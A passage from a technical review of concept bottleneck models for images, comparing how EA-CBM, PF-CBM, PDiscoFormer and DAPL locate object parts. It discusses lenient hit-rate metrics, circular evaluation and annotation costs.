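- **Matching.** The average features inside the wing region should fit the wing concept better than any other concept.
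- **Grounding.** The map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- **Perturbation.** Blurring the region should lower the concept's score more than blurring a similar area elsewhere on the object, which should hardly change the score.

The researchers measured location with a hit rate, counting a hit when a 90 by 90 pixel window around the strongest point of a heatmap touched the labeled region. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other concept bottleneck models. These rates are averages over five datasets, excluding CUB, which has only part locations.

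The window makes the test lenient. A square region that covers 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, and a randomly placed window would touch it about 25% of the time. A peak on a bird's cheek could easily count as a hit for its beak. EA-CBM still leads by a large margin, but its hit rate for small regions ranged from 65.6% on architectural details to 99.8% on faces.

Yan and colleagues trained the model with different losses and tested whether its concepts depended on the correct parts. They removed the correct part from each test photograph and, separately, similar areas elsewhere on the object, then counted how often removing the correct part lowered the concept's score more. This should happen about half the time for a concept that does not depend on the part. The table shows the results on CUB.

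| Region losses | Hit rate | Correct part matters more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved nearly all the heatmaps to the right place but barely increased the scores' dependence on the correct parts. The perturbation loss made the scores depend on the correct parts, but most heatmaps still peaked elsewhere. A model can evidently learn to place its heatmaps correctly without learning to base its scores on the correct parts, and vice versa.

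On CUB, the region losses did not make the concept predictions more accurate. Mean average precision for the attributes was 32.8% without them and 32.0% with all three. A model may therefore locate the wing and base its black-wing prediction on it, but still get the color wrong. The perturbation loss did help on a small dataset of building facades, where versions trained with it scored 80.5% to 82.7% and versions without it scored 76.2% to 79.6%.

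### What a score on familiar labels proves

PF-CBM and EA-CBM both learn from part annotations and are tested with the same kind of annotation on new photographs. A high score shows that the model can find parts in photographs it has not seen, but not that the concept's evidence comes from those parts, as EA-CBM's hit rate of 98.2% without the perturbation loss shows. PF-CBM's pointing accuracy of 70.4% also doesn't establish where its evidence comes from, because Ramachandram did not remove parts from the photographs.

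The perturbation results are open to a milder version of this objection, because training rewards EA-CBM for reacting more to the loss of the correct part, and the test measures that same reaction. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by filling the removed area with blurred content and noise in training but with a plain color in the test. However, the regions still come from the same annotations. Replacing the background, or swapping a bird's wing for another bird's, would be a more independent test.

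PDiscoFormer's IoU on flowers is only 69.6%, but this result is less circular. The model was trained without foreground masks, so they provide an independent check on where its parts are. Researchers who train with masks can keep some of this independence by testing with another kind of annotation that they left out of training. DAPL partly does this, since it trains on foreground masks and calculates Coverage from part annotations.

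More detailed labels do not always take more work to make. PF-CBM needed at most 405 points, 15 on each of 27 photographs, to reach a pointing accuracy of 52.8%. EA-CBM reached a hit rate of 81.7% on CUB with regions marked on 200 photographs. DAPL uses a mask for each of the roughly 6,000 training photographs, but the masks give it no information about individual parts. The methods use different backbones and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, for a new dataset of similar objects, marking parts on a few dozen photographs looks like a better first step than drawing thousands of outlines.

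A pretrained detector can reduce the work further when a photograph contains several objects. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses such a detector to crop the objects and calculates concepts for each crop, without any new region labels. The background can still affect the decision, because the method also uses concepts from the whole image and the rectangular crops include some background.

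If there is no budget for labels, PDiscoFormer's background map is the best-supported choice among these methods, as long as the object rarely fills the frame. A few hundred masks reserved for testing would show whether its assumption about the border holds for the new photographs. Removing parts from some of those photographs would show whether the scores depend on the regions the maps mark.
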